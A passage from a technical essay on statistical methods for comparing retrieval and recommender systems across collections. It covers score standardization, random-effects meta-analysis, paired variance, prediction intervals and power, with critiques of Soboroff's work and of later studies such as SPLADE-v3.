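and the standardized score is Φ(z), the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose the reference runs average 0.10 on a hard topic with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a system scores 0.20. Its z is 2 and its standardized score is 0.98. On an easy topic, where the reference runs average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20, a score of 0.70 gives a z of 0.5 and a standardized score of only 0.69. The raw score is much higher on the easy topic, but the system beat the field by more on the hard one.

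Standardization also stops a few topics from dominating the mean. Urbano, De Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *A New Perspective on Score Standardization*, tested several versions on two TREC datasets. These included a simpler formula by Sakai, 0.15z + 0.5, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. Their own version uses the share of reference systems with lower scores, so it doesn't assume a normal distribution. All the versions gave paired t-tests more power than raw scores did. In comparisons of different systems on separate sets of topics, standardization roughly doubled the power without increasing false alarms.

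That second test was easier than a real comparison between collections. Each pair of topic sets came from one dataset, so both had the same reference systems. In practice, two collections may have reference runs from different decades. A system one standard deviation above the average in 1999 could be well below the average in 2019, and its standardized score would not show this.

Soboroff standardizes the scores for nine collections and runs a paired t-test in each. Stemming makes a significant difference in three of them and feedback in five. If stemming had no effect anywhere, three or more significant results in nine independent tests would occur less than 1% of the time, so it probably has an effect in some collections. This is consistent with the summary interval, which is for the average effect and allows for variation between collections. The other six results aren't evidence that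 stemming does nothing in those collections, since a test with 50 topics often misses a small effect.

In Soboroff's table of feedback results, the confidence intervals mistakenly have the opposite sign to their differences. He attributes this to numerical error, but a reversed subtraction fits the figures better. Subtracting the treatment from the baseline would give the right interval with its signs flipped, whereas numerical error would more likely change the last few digits. A reversed subtraction would not change the p-values of a two-sided test, so the count of five significant results could still be right.

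There are good reasons to prefer meta-analysis to standardization, as Soboroff does. Meta-analysis needs only the baseline and the treatment, while standardization also needs a suitable set of reference runs, which a new or privately built collection may lack. Meta-analysis can also report a difference in the original measure. Standardized scores are on another scale, and Urbano and colleagues caution against using them to draw conclusions about raw scores. Finally, standardization doesn't by itself combine the results, so a researcher who gets three successes in nine t-tests still has to decide what they show overall.

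However, a researcher could use both methods by standardizing the scores, calculating the mean difference in each collection and then combining those differences by meta-analysis. This might reduce the variation between collections caused only by differences in topic difficulty, provided the reference runs were of similar quality.

### A gain over what?

Soboroff says that a summary effect holds only for the stated baseline. His stemming result applies to BM25 in ATIRE, and stemming might have a larger or smaller effect with another ranking method. Meta-analysis also cannot make up for a weak baseline.

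Adding collections can make a weak baseline more misleading. A researcher might compare a new method with a badly tuned version of BM25 and find a gain of 0.03, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.04. Proper tuning might have raised the baseline by 0.03 too. If so, each further collection would narrow the interval around a gain that would disappear against a well-tuned baseline. The random-effects model does not correct for this, because a weakness that inflates the gain equally on every collection adds nothing to the variation between collections.

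Gains over the same baseline may also fail to add up. Stemming and feedback both help a query match words that the searcher didn't type. Feedback may add "connecting" to a search for "connected," which leaves less for a stemmer to do. If each technique improves on plain BM25 by 0.01, a system that uses both won't necessarily improve on it by 0.02.

Researchers could test this with the same formulas by running four systems on each collection: the baseline, the baseline with stemming, the baseline with feedback, and the baseline with both. The effect to combine would be

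both − stemming only − feedback only + baseline

If the mean scores were 0.263 with both techniques, 0.260 with either one alone and 0.250 with neither, the second technique would add 0.010 on its own but only 0.003 once the first was in place, a difference of −0.007. Soboroff's two experiments measure each technique separately, so they can't show how much either would add to a system that already used the other.

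## What changes when systems are compared topic by topic?

Each of these combinations needs a standard error for the difference between two systems. Soboroff's 2014 and 2018 papers both treat the two systems as independent samples, as if they had answered different topics, although they answered the same ones. A topic that is hard for one system is usually hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Ignoring this makes the difference look much less certain than it is. In the stemming experiment, it probably also hid how much the effect varies between collections.

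### The variance of a difference

Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the two systems' scores over n topics, and r the correlation between those scores. The variance of the difference in means is

(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂) ÷ n

For independent samples, r is zero and the last term disappears. If both standard deviations are 0.2, there are 50 topics and r is 0.9, the standard error is 0.040 when one ignores the pairing and 0.013 when one includes it. For an observed gain of 0.03, the first gives an interval from about −0.05 to 0.11 and the second an interval from 0.005 to 0.055. When the two standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance as much as using ten times as many topics would.

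Correlations this high are plausible. The score differences between systems A and B had a standard deviation of about 0.15. If each system's own scores varied as much as weaver1's, which had a standard deviation of 0.24, r would be about 0.8. Two settings of one system should correlate more strongly than that. A researcher with the per-topic scores doesn't need r and can get the same answer directly from the standard deviation of the differences.

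### Reading two intervals side by side

In 2014 Soboroff gave a rule for comparing two systems' intervals by eye. If the intervals just touch, p is about 0.01, and if they overlap by about half of one side, p is about 0.05. The rule is for independent means, and he says retrieval experiments of this kind meet that condition.

For independent means of equal precision, the rule is roughly right. When two intervals just touch, the means are 2.8 standard errors of the difference apart, which gives a p-value slightly below 0.01. But the rule fails for systems A and B, whose MAPs were 0.258 and 0.206. If each interval extended 0.069 either side of the mean, as weaver1's does, A's would run from 0.189 to 0.327 and B's from 0.137 to 0.275. The intervals would overlap by more than 60% of their length, and an independent-samples test would give a p-value of nearly 0.3, whereas the paired t-test gave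 0.015.

As long as r is positive, a gap between the intervals is still good evidence of a difference, but an overlap is weak evidence either way. With r at 0.9 and p at 0.05, the intervals can overlap by more than three quarters of their length.

Soboroff partly saw this, noting at the end of the paper that an interval for the mean difference would be narrower, as with a paired t-test, and leaving effect sizes to future work. He also concludes that some measures need more topics to distinguish systems, but comparing the systems topic by topic would remove some of that need.

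### The same assumption in 2018

The 2018 paper uses effect sizes, but Soboroff still assumes independence. His code gives each system's mean and standard deviation to metafor, an R package for meta-analysis, and selects the option "MD". According to R Documentation's *Calculate Effect Sizes and Outcome Measures*, "MD" is for two independent groups. The option for matched pairs, "MC", also requires the correlation. His choice of "MD" is a little surprising, because the replicates study he wrote with Voorhees and Samarov a year earlier gave each topic its own effect, which is a form of pairing.

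A researcher who has the per-topic differences can easily fix the error by entering the standard deviation of those differences in "MC" as the first system's and setting the second system's standard deviation and the correlation to zero.

### Stemming again

Soboroff didn't report the correlation between his runs, so the table below can only illustrate how pairing would change his result. It uses his ten stemming effects as rounded in the paper, which average about 0.015. It assumes an independent-samples standard error of 0.038 in every collection and treats the ten collections as separate, even though some share documents. T is the estimated standard deviation of the true effects between collections. The last column is a prediction interval, a range for the true effect in one new collection.

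| Assumed r | Standard error per collection | Q | T | Summary interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.038 | 4 | 0 | −0.01 to 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.017 | 21 | 0.020 | 0.00 to 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 43 | 0.023 | 0.00 to 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 0.008 | 86 | 0.025 | 0.00 to 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.07 |

The first row reproduces the interval Soboroff published. Q would average 9 if the true effect were the same everywhere, so a Q of 4 means the ten effects vary less than their standard errors predict. A Q this low occurs by chance about one time in nine, but standard errors that are too large would also tend to produce one.

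When r is 0.9, Q is 43 and the effects clearly differ between collections. This is consistent with the paired t-tests on standardized scores, which were significant in three of nine collections.

The summary interval is the same in the last three rows because the ten observed effects don't change. With a smaller standard error, sampling error explains less of their scatter and real differences between collections explain more. Once r is above about 0.52, the two parts add up to the same total, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact value of r. Stemming probably helps slightly on average, but it could easily hurt in a particular collection.

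### What the summary interval predicts

Soboroff claims that the summary interval predicts how a technique will perform on similar collections. But, as Deeks and colleagues warn, that interval is only for the average effect. IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016), in *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, recommend reporting a prediction interval as well, calculated as

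summary effect ± t × √(T² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the summary and t has k − 1 degrees of freedom for k studies. With more studies SE shrinks toward zero, but T² does not. For stemming with r at 0.9, t is 2.26, T² is 0.00055 and SE is 0.0083, so the interval extends 0.056 on either side. The score difference that a researcher actually observes in a new collection would vary somewhat more, because its topics add sampling error of their own.

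The two kinds of interval are nearly the same when T² is zero, as in the table's first row. The claim was therefore almost right for Soboroff's own figures, but only because the standard errors were too large for the variation between collections to show.

An estimate of zero variation is weak evidence that there is none. IntHout and colleagues took 441 statistically significant medical meta-analyses with an estimate of zero and recalculated them assuming a small amount of variation between studies. About 75% of the prediction intervals then included the possibility of no effect. Among 479 significant meta-analyses with an estimate above zero, 72% of the intervals included that possibility, and 20% included an effect as large as the summary effect but in the opposite direction.

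One of their examples is a review of seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps. On average, steroids reduced symptoms by 0.51 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.96. The prediction interval ran from a reduction of 1.60 to an increase of 0.58, and they estimated a 14.7% chance that steroids would have no benefit in a new setting. The same calculation for stemming, with r at 0.9, gives a little over a one in four chance that stemming would do harm in a new collection. In *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) propose routinely reporting a figure of this kind, the expected proportion of comparable studies in which the treatment helps or harms.

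Prediction intervals have weaknesses too. The formula assumes that true effects are normally distributed and that the new collection is like the old ones. Ten collections of English news and web pages can't show what stemming would do for Finnish or for computer code. T² is also imprecise when there are few studies. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution even with methods whose average coverage is close to 95%.

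### How many collections?

Soboroff also calculated the power of a meta-analysis, which is the chance of a significant result when the effect is real. For an effect of 0.016, about what he found for stemming, ten collections gave a power of 18.9%. Reaching 80%, the usual target, would take 60 or more collections. For an effect of 0.05, ten would be enough.

These figures would be too pessimistic even if the two runs were independent. Soboroff calculates the variance of an effect by adding the variance of the observed effects to their average sampling variance. But observed effects differ partly because of sampling error, so this counts sampling error twice. He should have added T² instead, because its formula already removes sampling error.

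The next table recalculates the power for an effect of 0.016 from the same rounded stemming data.

| Calculation | Power with 10 collections | Collections for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples, sampling error counted twice | 19% | 66 |
| Independent samples, counted once | 27% | 45 |
| Paired, r = 0.9 | 49% | 22 |
| Paired, unlimited topics in each collection | 58% | 17 |

Pairing cuts the number of collections by about half, but 22 is still more than most researchers use.

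The last row bears on Soboroff's complaint in 2014 that significance is easy to get by adding topics. That is true within one collection, but not for the average effect across collections. Even unlimited topics would raise the power only from 49% to 58%, because they don't reduce the variation between collections. A researcher who wants to show that a technique works in general has to find more collections. This is a better reason for meta-analysis than any Soboroff gives for avoiding significance tests.

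### Neural retrieval models

Meta-analysis suits neural retrieval models because researchers often train them on one collection and want to know whether they work on others. In *Introducing Neural Bag of Whole-Words with ColBERTer*, Hofstätter, Khattab and colleagues (2022) followed Soboroff's proposal when they tested ColBERTer, a model that compares queries and documents using learned vectors for each word. They trained it on MS MARCO, a large set of web search queries and passages, and tested it on seven collections from other domains, including medicine, news and podcasts. They scored the rankings with nDCG@10, which divides the discounted cumulative gain of the top ten results by the highest value possible. They first removed unjudged passages so that a new model wouldn't lose points for finding passages that no assessor had seen.

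ColBERTer was significantly better than BM25 overall. Its summary effect against TAS-B, a neural model that uses a single vector per passage, was positive but not significant. Hofstätter and colleagues repeat Soboroff's claim that confidence intervals are predictive. On the medical collection TripClick, the interval for ColBERTer's gain over BM25 ran from 0.09 to 0.25 standard deviations, and they expect the effect to fall in that range 95% of the time.

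The Ranger toolkit grew out of this analysis. Sertkan and colleagues calculate each variance from the per-topic differences, which corrects Soboroff's independence error. They compared the smallest version of ColBERTer with TAS-B on the same seven collections and found a significant summary gain of 0.05 in nDCG@10. Five of the seven gains were individually significant. The result is stronger than the one from 2022, but the change can't be attributed to pairing because the earlier analysis used standardized differences and may have tested a different version of the model.

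Lassance, Déjean and colleagues (2024), in *SPLADE-v3*, used Ranger on a much larger scale. SPLADE-v3 is a neural model that weights the words in a text, along with related words that don't appear in it. On 44 query sets, the model was significantly better than BM25 on most and significantly worse on three: Touché-2020, whose queries seek arguments, and two sets from a TREC track with very many queries. They suspect that the TREC documents were too long for the model, but they have no explanation for Touché-2020, where other neural models have the same problem.

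Three bad results out of 44 are useful to know about, and an average would have hidden them. But the 44 sets are not all independent, since several share documents. Soboroff would have grouped those. Eight use passages from versions of MS MARCO, the source of the model's training data, so results on them are weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

### Seven recommender datasets

Sertkan, Althammer and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Effect-Size-Based Meta-Analysis for Multi-Dataset Evaluation*, extend the method to recommender systems, which suggest products or films based on people's past ratings. They compare systems user by user instead of topic by topic. Like Hofstätter and colleagues, they cite Soboroff for the idea that confidence intervals predict future outcomes, and their own results are a good test of that idea.

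One experiment added bias terms, which allow for generous raters and popular items, to a standard model. This reduced the error in predicted ratings on all seven datasets. The summary effect was −0.59 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.73 to −0.45. Only two of the seven effects lie inside that interval. Four are between −0.03 and −0.22, and one, for Amazon clothing, is −3.08.

A prediction interval would be of limited help. The published weights and summary interval imply a T of about 0.19, which gives a prediction interval from roughly −1.1 to −0.1. Three of the seven effects fall outside even that interval. The seven effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly six times T. The DerSimonian-Laird estimate of T is low because it weights each dataset by its precision, so a film dataset with almost 70,000 users dominates it and the clothing dataset has little influence.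 An interval around the unweighted average, based on the scatter of the seven effects, would run from about −1.7 to 0.3. The bias terms helped on every dataset, but these data are not enough to establish how much they help on average.

Another experiment compared two ranking methods. The summary gain was 0.03 in nDCG@10, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.05. On the three film datasets the gains were 0.05 or 0.06, and on the four retail datasets they were between −0.01 and 0.02. No dataset had a gain of 0.03. The forest plot makes the split obvious, and Sertkan and colleagues sensibly ran separate analyses, which gave summary gains of 0.06 for films and 0.00 for retail.

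### Is the plain average meaningless?

Researchers commonly report a model's average nDCG@10 over BEIR, a benchmark of retrieval datasets from many domains. Ranger's developers object that this average is meaningless because nDCG depends on the task. Lassance and colleagues still report it alongside their meta-analysis. SPLADE-v3 averages 51.7 out of 100 on 13 BEIR datasets, and its predecessor averages 50.7.

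The objection is too strong when both systems run on the same datasets. The difference between the two averages equals the average of the 13 differences, so it already combines effect sizes, with equal weights. A random-effects model also gives nearly equal weights when the effects vary widely. But the plain average doesn't show how uncertain it is or how much the effects vary.

SPLADE-v3 scored higher than its predecessor on six of the 13 BEIR datasets, lower on five and the same on two. Two datasets, Natural Questions and Touché-2020, accounted for 10.4 of the 12.6 points of total gain. Treating each dataset's difference as a single observation gives an average gain of 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 2.4. The BEIR average alone is therefore poor evidence that SPLADE-v3 is better, although the meta-analysis over the larger group of query sets does favor it.

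*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) takes a related approach to comparing retrievers built on large language models. It fits one mixed-effects model to the nDCG@10 of every query, with terms for the retriever, a factor of interest and their interaction, and a random effect for each dataset's difficulty. The model handles datasets of very different sizes and uses individual scores instead of a summary from each dataset. However, the random effect shifts all the retrievers' scores on a dataset by the same amount. To capture what T² measures, a model also needs a random effect that lets one retriever's advantage over another vary between datasets.
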